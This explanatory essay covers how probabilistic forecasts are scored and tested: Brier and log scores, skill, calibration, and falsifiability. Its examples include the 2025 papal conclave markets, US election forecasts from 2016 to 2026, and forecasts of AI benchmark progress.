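A low Brier score, like a high count of right answers, may only mean that the task was easy. In a desert where rain falls on 2 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 2 per cent chance of rain every day has an average Brier score of about 0.02, and a perfect score is zero. This is a base-rate forecast, which uses only the long-run frequency of each outcome and no information about the particular day. Meteorologists call it climatology.

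Skill is the improvement over such a reference forecast. For scores in which zero is perfect,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ reference forecast's average score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference forecast has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. In the desert, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.0147 has a skill of 0.25, because that score is 25 per cent lower than the base-rate forecast's 0.0196.

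A skill score can depend heavily on the choice of reference forecast. Suppose the long-run frequencies of B's four bands are 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and B's probabilities for tomorrow are correct. The base-rate forecast then has an expected log score of 1.27 bits, compared with 1.23 for B and 2.00 for A. B's expected skill is 39 per cent measured against A's even split but only 3 per cent against the base rate, because most of B's advantage over A came from knowing the local climate.

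Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score averaged over separate forecasts can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. The Brier proof above shows why. Always forecasting p when the base rate is q adds (p − q)² to the average score, so a constant 50 per cent does worse than always forecasting the base rate, unless the two are equal. A forecaster can therefore beat one unskilled forecast and lose to another. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest asking forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast.

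Analysts often calculate the base rate they use as a reference forecast from the same days they are scoring, so the reference uses information nobody had beforehand. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the Brier skill score is then no longer strictly proper, although the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, note that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same forecasting situations.

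### The likelihood ratio between two forecasts

The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecast gave to what happened, divided by the probability that a rival gave it. On a dry day, B's ratio against A is 0.70 ÷ 0.25, or 2.8. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of this ratio:

A's score − B's score = −log₂(0.25) + log₂(0.70) = log₂(2.8) ≈ 1.49 bits.

Over several days, the differences in log score add up and the likelihood ratios multiply. After two dry days and one with light rain, B's forecasts have given that sequence of weather about 6.3 times the probability that A's did (2.8 × 2.8 × 0.8). Gneiting and Raftery note that for forecasts fully specified in advance, this ratio is the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data support one model over another. The statistician I. J. Good called its logarithm the "weight of evidence" in 1952.

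The likelihood ratio is also the factor by which B's money would be multiplied in a bet against A. Suppose A sells tickets for 25 pence each that pay £1 if a particular band occurs, and B divides £100 among the bands according to B's probabilities. If the day is dry, the £70 B spent on "none" returns £280, which is 2.8 times the original £100. If heavy rain falls, the £2 B spent on that band returns £8, which is 0.08 times the original £100.

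### The markets and the 2025 conclave

On 8 May 2025, the Catholic cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV. Polymarket and Kalshi, two websites where people bet on future events, had run markets on the result. Their contracts pay a dollar if the named person wins, so a price of 2 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 2 per cent.

When the conclave opened on 7 May, Polymarket gave Pietro Parolin a 30 per cent chance, Luis Antonio Tagle 19 per cent, and five other cardinals between 6 and 12 per cent each, according to The Washington Times (2025). Prevost wasn't among them. The Ringer (2025) had left him off its list of contenders that day because gambling sites gave him only around 1 or 2 per cent. CNN (2025) reports the same range for both Polymarket and Kalshi before white smoke announced a decision, and calls the outcome a "big miss". CoinDesk's *Bettors Lose Millions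 Predicting the New Pope as Polymarket Edge Fizzles Out* (2025) puts him at about 1 per cent on Polymarket and describes the bettors as "very wrong indeed".

A probability of 1 or 2 per cent was more than Prevost would have got from somebody who knew only that one of the 133 voting cardinals would win. Dividing the probability equally would have given him 1/133, or about 0.75 per cent. The table compares this with several prices for Prevost.

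| Probability for Prevost | Log score (bits) | Likelihood ratio against an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.64 | 2.66 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 1.33 |
| 0.75% (equal split) | 7.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 7.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.3% | 8.38 | 0.40 |

The markets gave the winner a 1 to 2 per cent chance, more than the equal split did. Ignoring fees, a gambler who had bet $1 on each of the 133 electors would have got back between $50 and $100 of the $133 staked when Prevost won. The markets' lead was small and may at times have disappeared. *Ludere in Leone*, in The Spectator, reports that Polymarket had Prevost at less than 1 per cent shortly before the white smoke.

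The Brier score reverses the result. Treating the reported Polymarket prices as probabilities, the market scores between about 1.12 and 1.15, while the equal split scores 0.99. The market does worse because it put so much weight on particular cardinals who didn't win, above all Parolin and Tagle. It would have beaten the equal split only if one of its four leading candidates had been elected. Its prices implied a 70 per cent chance of that, and so about a three in ten chance that it would do worse than the equal split.

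Some observers thought the favourites' prices were too high. Silver, a forecaster who consults for Polymarket, argues in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* that bettors had so little information that they should have hedged much more. He thinks that press coverage of the frontrunners and the betting odds reinforced each other. A prominent Polymarket trader known as Domer also told followers that Parolin and Tagle were overpriced, according to CoinDesk. The Brier result fits this criticism, but one election can't establish it.

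How well the markets compare with an equal split depends on whose names are on the list, so a fair comparison has to fix the list before anyone knows the winner. Any baptized Catholic man is eligible, as Silver notes, and a list wider than the electors would make the markets look better. A shorter list could make them look worse. Several news organizations included Prevost among their possible successors, and an equal split over 20 names including his would have given him 5 per cent, far more than either market did. An equal split over 20 names without his would have given him zero probability, and its log score would have been infinite.

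The markets' 1 or 2 per cent for Prevost before the white smoke therefore doesn't by itself show that they failed. It was slightly more than a forecaster with no knowledge of the candidates would have given him. But the markets showed little skill, and their confidence in the favourites worsened their Brier score.

Polymarket did worse after the smoke appeared, because the cardinals had needed only four ballots and traders took this as a sign that a frontrunner had won. Domer recalls in Danco (2025), *Prediction Path Screenshots*, that Parolin rose to about 65 per cent, with Tagle near 20, while Prevost was available at 200 to 1, or about 0.5 per cent. A post reproduced by Futurism (2025) puts Prevost at 0.3 per cent when his election was announced. At either price, the market had given the new pope less weight than an equal split, and its Brier score had risen to about 1.45. On Kalshi, Parolin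 reached 78 per cent, but InGame's *Did The White Smoke From The Vatican Cause Kalshi To Crash?* reports that Prevost stayed at around 1 per cent until just before he appeared on the balcony. Kalshi therefore kept its narrow lead on the log score but did even worse than Polymarket on the Brier score.

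## What one event, or a run of events, can show about a forecaster

The conclave was a single event, and a score for a single event reflects luck as well as skill. On a dry day, B's forecast of a 70 per cent chance of no rain scores well, but a reckless guess of 95 per cent would have scored better. To judge a forecaster rather than a single forecast, we need either a long record or an event to which rival forecasters gave very different probabilities.

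### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, rain should fall on about 70 of them. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. Sharp probabilities for a yes-or-no event are close to 0 or 100 per cent, and sharp forecasts of a quantity have narrow prediction intervals.

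Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Suppose rain falls on 30 per cent of days in a town. One forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance every day. Another announces 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the others, and rain follows at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gives only the base rate, which might help the town plan a reservoir but can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The constant forecast has an average Brier score of 0.21, against 0.09 for the sharper one.

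Sharpness is useless without calibration. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to forecast a 100% or a 0% chance of rain makes forecasts that are as sharp as possible, but their average Brier score is 0.5.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both qualities, and a standard formula separates its parts. Suppose a forecaster has made N forecasts, and we group them by the stated probability. In group k, the forecaster gave the probability pₖ to nₖ events, and a fraction oₖ of them happened. The fraction of all N events that happened is ō. Then

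Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² / N,

resolution = Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² / N,

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a lower figure is better, and zero means they all match. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so a higher figure is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

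Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives an example with 64 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The average Brier score is 0.199, which is the reliability (0.012) minus the resolution (0.061) plus the uncertainty (0.249). A forecaster who gave all 64 events the overall frequency of 47 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, with a reliability of zero, but would also have a resolution of zero and so a worse Brier score of 0.249. Calibration alone is therefore a poor test of skill.

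Luck affects the reliability figure too, because observed frequencies in small groups rarely match the true probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used these five probabilities equally often would expect a reliability of about 0.010 from 64 events, so Kolassa's figure of 0.012 is not by itself a sign of a problem. The table does show a problem, because two of the eight events that the forecaster had called impossible happened, and luck can't explain that. Those two events would make the log score infinite, but they add only about 0.03 to the average Brier score.

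### A calibration test that wrong forecasts can pass

For a quantity such as rainfall, statisticians often check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the probability the forecast gave to an outcome no greater than the one that occurred. If a forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of at most 5 millimetres of rain, and exactly 5 fell, the PIT value is 0.3.

Over many days, a histogram of a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should be flat between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. A hump in the middle suggests the forecast distributions are too wide. A U shape suggests they are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in the tails. A slope suggests the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

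Gneiting and colleagues showed how much this test can miss. On each of 10,000 simulated days, a computer drew a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the day's outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters issued a distribution each day:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and gave the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
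- The unfocused forecaster knew μ but blended the true distribution with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, chose at random between a distribution centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but too much spread.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width of those intervals | Log score (natural logarithm) | CRPS |
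|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters had nearly flat PIT histograms, and their 90 per cent intervals contained about 90 per cent of outcomes. Hamill's forecaster gave a wrong distribution every day, but the errors cancelled out over the record. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one fail another check, which compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall spread of outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes that check, and only its wide intervals and poor scores reveal its weakness.

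The log scores of the ideal and climatological forecasters differ by 0.34, so each day typically multiplies the likelihood ratio between them by about 1.4. After ten days the ratio is typically around 30 to 1 in favour of the ideal forecaster, whereas we couldn't distinguish the two from 10,000 days of PIT values.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest forecasts satisfying a strict enough form of calibration would be the ideal ones. They also constructed forecasts that satisfy the probability integral transform (PIT) condition and are sharper than the ideal forecasts, but are still wrong. A comparison of forecasters should therefore use a proper scoring rule as well as checks of calibration and sharpness.

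### What one election showed in 2016

A single event can be strong evidence if two forecasters gave it very different probabilities. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) lists four forecasts from the morning of the election between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump | Log score after Trump won (bits) | Likelihood ratio against the Princeton forecast |
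|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 28% | 1.84 | 28 |
| The New York Times | 91% | 9% | 3.47 | 9 |
| The Huffington Post | 98% | 2% | 5.64 | 2 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% | 6.64 | 1 |

FiveThirtyEight, then run by Nate Silver, gave the winner 28 times the probability that the Princeton group did. A reader who had considered the two equally credible before the election should afterwards have favoured FiveThirtyEight by 28 to 1. A reader who had trusted the Princeton group ten times as much should still have come to favour FiveThirtyEight, by 2.8 to 1. When forecasters agree on the favourite, an upset is much more informative than the expected result. If Clinton had won, the ratio would have been only 99 to 72, or about 1.4 to 1, in favour of the Princeton group.

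Trump's win is strong evidence only against the forecasts that had nearly ruled it out. It does not show that FiveThirtyEight was right to give Clinton a 72 per cent chance. A forecaster who called the race even would have given Trump 1.8 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight did, and a supporter certain of his victory would have given him 3.6 times as much.

Crane and Martin object to judging forecasts by results at all. They think an analysis should be judged before the outcome, by whether its data are relevant, its model is sound and its probabilities have a clear meaning. They also ask what scale anyone could use to compare 99 per cent with 72. The likelihood ratio provides one once the result is known, but their principles help explain why the ratio was so large. Sam Wang of the Princeton group blamed unusually large errors in the state polls. Crane and Martin reply that allowing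 for such errors is the modeller's job, and a model that had allowed for them would not have reached 99 per cent.

Prediction markets had a similar upset in August 2026, when a candidate named Hong lost a Wisconsin election after Kalshi's market had put her chances at 95 per cent. Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", as Fortune (2026) reports. They are right that one loss can't refute the price, but this loss does count against it, because a forecaster who had given Hong 80 per cent would have given her defeat a 20 per cent chance, four times Kalshi's figure. A better test is whether about one in 20 of all Kalshi's 95 per cent favourites lost.

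### The scores from the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Morris, one of FiftyPlusOne's forecasters, ranked its final House forecast first among the eight forecasters and markets he compared. All eight had made the Democrats strong favourites, so the result could reveal little about which of them was better.

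It could hardly separate them from a base-rate forecast either. Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026*, a post published on election day, that since 1954 the Democrats had won the House in every midterm under a Republican president except 2002. That is nine out of ten, so the table includes a forecaster who knew only this record and said 90 per cent.

| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | FiftyPlusOne's likelihood ratio against it |
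|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 1.02 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 1.04 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 1.04 |
| The Economist and Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.005–0.006 | 1.05–1.07 |
| Base rate since 1954 | 90% | 0.010 | 1.09 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 1.10 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 1.17 |

The likelihood ratio of 1.02 between FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's current site, is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than their Brier scores, which make the gap look large because FiftyPlusOne's is about a fifth of Silver Bulletin's. If the two sites repeated their probabilities and the Democrats won every time, it would take about 160 elections for the ratio to reach the 28 to 1 that a single election produced in 2016. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these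 forecasters first.

The Senate result was more informative because the forecasts differed more. Silver Bulletin gave the Democrats an 82 per cent chance, FiftyPlusOne 79, Polymarket 76, Kalshi 75.5 and The Economist about 50. Silver Bulletin's probability was therefore about 1.6 times The Economist's, but only 1.04 times FiftyPlusOne's.

Morris remarks that the Democrats won both chambers, "so the higher number was the better one". The higher number did score better, as it always does when the event happens, but this is a poor way to identify the better forecaster, because by that standard the best forecast of any event that happens is 100 per cent. Suppose the Democrats' true chance of winning the Senate was 79 per cent. A forecaster who exaggerated it to 99 per cent would score better than an honest one whenever the Democrats won, which is 79 per cent of the time. But the exaggerator's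 expected Brier score would be worse, 0.21 against 0.17, because of the heavy penalty when the Democrats lost.

The same objection applies to Morris's count of days. FiftyPlusOne's forecasts for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the election, but the 95 forecasts for each chamber concern a single result. Because the Democrats won, whichever forecaster gave them the higher probability on a given day necessarily scored better for that day.

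Morris also writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have a Brier score of 0, but calibration makes only the reliability term zero. Only a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0. A calibrated forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, and one of 98 per cent has an expected score of about 0.02, some 65 times the 0.0003 that FiftyPlusOne received. FiftyPlusOne's score shows that the favourite won, but it is almost no evidence about calibration.

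Individual races are a better test because there are hundreds of them and some are close. The New York Times scored forecasts of these races throughout the campaign. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the newspaper found FiftyPlusOne the most accurate over the whole cycle, with prediction markets ahead in the final days. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's conclusion that for most of the race the markets "performed no better than election forecasts", but did better near election day as the polls and forecasts went stale.

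Morris complains that the newspaper left out control of the House and Senate, where FiftyPlusOne had beaten the markets. Including those results would have added only two outcomes, and nearly everybody expected one of them.

### How many events a verdict needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of many independent events whose true chance is 60 per cent. To detect the error, we can count how many events happen and reject the forecaster's claim if there are too few. A common standard allows a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a correct claim and asks for an 80 per cent chance of catching a false one. If p is the claimed probability and q the true one, the number of events needed is approximately

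n = [(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 and 80 per cent. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.458 + 0.842 × 0.490, or about 1.166. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 136 events. If the forecaster's claim were true, we would expect about 95 of them to happen, and we would reject the claim if about 86 or fewer did.

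The number of events needed rises steeply as the gap between the claimed and true chances narrows. If the true chance were 65 per cent, the test would need about 534 events. The two leading House forecasts in 2026 gave chances of 98 and 96 per cent. Telling a claimed 98 per cent from a true 96 would take roughly 400 elections, or about 800 years at one every two years. Large errors take far fewer events to detect. If a forecaster keeps saying 99 per cent when the true chance is 72, five events are enough. The probability of at least one upset among the five is just under 5 per cent if the claim is correct, but 81 per cent if the true chance is 72.

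In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to elections held every four years. They imagined a forecaster who picks the winner in a fixed share of elections and a pundit who tosses a coin, and calculated how long it would take before the forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of having picked more winners than the pundit.

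| Share of winners the forecaster picks | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had picked three winners out of four, which corresponds to the 75 per cent row. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5 per cent chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5 per cent chance of being behind, and a 50 per cent chance of being level.

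Grimmer and colleagues also tested probability forecasts. They supposed that the favourite's true chance was always 89 per cent, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and that a perfect forecaster always gave that figure. On the Brier score, this forecaster would need 28 years to have a 95 per cent chance of a better record than someone who always said 50 per cent, 492 years against someone who always said 80 per cent, and 2,588 years against someone who always said 85 per cent. Grimmer and colleagues report the same waits under absolute error, which must be a mistake. Absolute error would put the perfect forecaster ahead of all three rivals as soon as the favourite had won more than half the elections, and three elections are enough for a 95 per cent chance of that.

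These calculations assume that elections are independent and that conditions never change, so real waits would probably be longer. The available record is too short to settle a long-running dispute between forecasters who rely on polls and those who use "fundamentals" such as economic growth and whether the president's party is seeking another term. Grimmer and colleagues found that the polls did better in 2008 and 2012 and the fundamentals in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points of the vote for the polls and 1.0 for the fundamentals.

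The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on The Economist's forecast, agreed that there are too few elections to rank serious forecasters. But in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* he called it an overstatement to say that doing so would take "decades to millennia". His main objection is that the comparison with a coin flip is based only on who won, though forecasters also predict the margin of victory. The elections of 1984 and 1996 were not close, and forecasts based on fundamentals correctly made the winners strong favourites.

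Recording the margin as well as the winner can strengthen the evidence for a forecaster or reverse it. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to win by 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3, while a rival expects a tie, with a standard deviation of 6. If we record only that the candidate won, the likelihood ratio is about 2 to 1 for the first forecaster, whatever the margin. If we also record that the margin was 8 points, the ratio rises to about 5 to 1. If the margin was 1 point instead, the ratio is about 7.5 to 1 for the rival.

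Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that if a forecaster began in 1980 and was right 85 per cent of the time, we could not tell them apart from a coin-flipping pundit until 2028. Gelman answered that this calculation still reduces each election to a win or a loss. The economist Rajiv Sethi told Gelman that a coin-flip forecaster would probably lose very large sums in a prediction market.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Gelman thinks the evidence can rule out very bad forecasts, such as those that gave Clinton a 99 per cent chance in 2016, but can't choose between reasonable ones. The sample sizes above support this view. Five elections may be enough to show that a claimed 99 per cent is false, but hundreds may not be enough to distinguish 98 per cent from 96.

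### States and districts that err together

A presidential election produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, and a midterm in 435 House districts, but these results are not independent tests of a forecaster because forecasts for different places tend to go wrong together. If polls everywhere miss the same kind of voter, a forecaster may get a dozen close states wrong for the same reason.

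Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case. Let N be the number of places in each election, T the number of elections, and σ² the variance of a single result, counted as 1 if the forecaster picked the winner and 0 otherwise. Let ρ be the correlation between any two such results in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

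Adding places shrinks the first term, but only more elections can reduce the second. It follows that N correlated places provide as much evidence as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, an illustrative figure, 51 places count as about 4.6 independent events and 435 districts as about 5. Adding more places can never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 5. The 136 events needed to tell 70 per cent from 60 would then take about 30 presidential elections, compared with three if the states were independent.

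State results still help. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and measured how long that model, which was correct by construction, would take to score reliably better than four other forecasts. With Brier scores for individual states, it took between 56 and 88 years. With the average error in the national electoral vote, it took 156 years against the forecast that was easiest to beat and more than 4,000 against The Economist's.

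Many state results are too easy to predict to be much evidence of skill. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, told Gelman that a coin-tosser doesn't know that Wyoming always votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Every serious forecaster gets such states right and so easily beats a coin-tosser on them. Morris suggested a tougher comparison, a forecast that assumes each state will vote roughly as it did last time. Grimmer and colleagues add that a forecaster can score better on average across the states and still be worse at predicting who wins the presidency, because a few large, close states decide the outcome.

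One shared error can affect the forecasts for several seats at once, as the 2026 Senate forecasts show. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris, who wrote on election morning that the Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls erred as they had in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, but only 50, short of a majority, if they erred as in recent presidential years. A forecaster who got those four extra seats wrong would have made one mistake about the polls, so counting four separate failures would exaggerate the evidence. One remedy is to ask forecasters for probabilities of whole combinations of results, then score the combination that occurred as a single outcome.

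### AI forecasts that missed on the same side

Many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 per cent a year before that. Both of his forecasts had been higher than most.

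More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

He reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were the least accurate, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

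Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, so not all the forecasts were too low. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and two were far too low. Two misses in the same direction prove little, since two independent misses would fall on the same side half the time.

The timing of the review also makes it easier to find forecasts that were too low. By October 2026, results could already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, but nobody could yet say that they would fall short of one. Todd suspects that his median forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies was too optimistic, but it was still unresolved. The timing doesn't explain a FrontierMath score of 94 per cent, but it affects any count of how many forecasts were too low or too high.

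The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides probabilities as well as medians. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred. One was winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI did in July 2025. The others were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

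| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The four results were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind them all. If they had been independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. The superforecasters would then have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. At the other extreme, suppose that AI good enough to win the Olympiad gold was sure to achieve the other three results. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, and the ratio falls to 3.7 to 1. The participants gave only a separate probability for each question,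 so nobody can calculate where the true ratio lies between these extremes.

The result counts against the superforecasters' view of AI even at the weaker extreme, because 2.3 per cent was a very low probability for something that happened. It is weaker evidence about their general ability. On the 38 questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

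Todd's explanation of his errors also suggests a shared cause. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts were all too low. Anyone else who hedged the same way would also have forecast too low, so a long list of low forecasts may largely reflect a single misjudgement.

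Misses in successive years are better evidence of a persistent bias, because forecasters have had a chance to correct it. In a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters set their first forecasts too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Other forecasters have come closer. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

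## Whether a forecast that rules nothing out can be refuted

A bad enough record can make a forecaster's probabilities very hard to believe, but it can't strictly contradict them. Suppose B gives heavy rain a 2 per cent chance every day, and it then rains heavily for 100 days in a row. B's forecasts gave that run a tiny probability, but not zero.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in 1935, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. His leading example was "all swans are white", which a single black swan would refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) point out in *Falsifiability* that an observation can strictly falsify a probability statement only if the statement gave it a probability of zero. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain gives both rain and no rain a probability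 above zero, so neither outcome can strictly falsify it. Popper recognised this as a difficulty for his account of science, and wrote that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification".

### Treating very unlikely events as impossible

The French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot had suggested a solution in 1843, which later writers call Cournot's principle. We treat events of very small probability as impossible, and if one occurs, we reject the forecast that made it so improbable. Popper's answer was similar. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) quotes him as calling for a "methodological decision" to rule out highly improbable events, while asking where high improbability begins. One day of heavy rain refutes B if the threshold is 5 per cent, but not if it is 1 per cent.

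Another problem is that improbable events happen constantly. In *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, Shafer gives the example of a lottery, in which one ticket will win although each had a tiny chance. Similarly, a fair coin tossed a million times has only about a 0.08 per cent chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times, yet no result could agree better with the claim that the coin is fair.

In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a falsifying rule that avoids this. In outline, the tester chooses a set of outcomes beforehand. Their combined probability must be small, and each must be much less likely than the most likely outcome. The forecast counts as refuted if the result falls in that set. For the million tosses, the set could contain every result more than 1,000 heads away from 500,000. A result of 510,000 heads would then refute the claim that the coin is fair, and 500,000 would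 not.

The tester still has to choose the threshold and the set of outcomes that would refute the forecast. Suppose a forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Temperatures below 16.1 or above 23.9 have a combined chance of 5 per cent, but so do temperatures within about an eighth of a degree of 20. The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that low probability alone doesn't determine which of these sets should refute the forecast. With Egon Pearson, he proposed choosing the set that would be most probable if the forecast were false. The best set therefore depends on how the forecast is false. If the forecaster tends to go too low, it is everything above 23.3 degrees, and if the forecaster tends to go too high, it is everything below 16.7. A temperature of 23.5 would refute the forecast if the tester had chosen everything above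 23.3, but not if the tester had chosen the two-sided set. Gillies objected that this approach artificially restricts the alternatives.

Genin accepts that any rule for declaring a refutation involves some arbitrary choices, but thinks the more important question is which claims are refutable at all. The claim that a coin is fair is refutable in the sense that we can set the risk of wrongly rejecting a fair coin as low as we like and still find a test whose chance of detecting a biased coin approaches certainty as the tosses accumulate. The claim that a coin is biased is not refutable in that sense, because the bias might be too small for the tosses so far to reveal. Genin proves that several definitions of this kind, from lenient to strict, classify the same claims as refutable.

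On Genin's view, a probability claim can give every result some chance and still be refutable. But Genin assumes some statistical regularity, such as repeated independent tosses of the same coin. A single papal conclave provides no such regularity, so anyone testing a forecast of one still needs a threshold.

### Crane and Martin's prediction sets

Crane and Martin use Cournot's principle to turn a probability forecast into a claim that can fail. They choose a small threshold α and report a prediction set containing every outcome with a probability above α. The prediction is valid if, under the forecaster's own model, the probability that the set misses the outcome is at most α.

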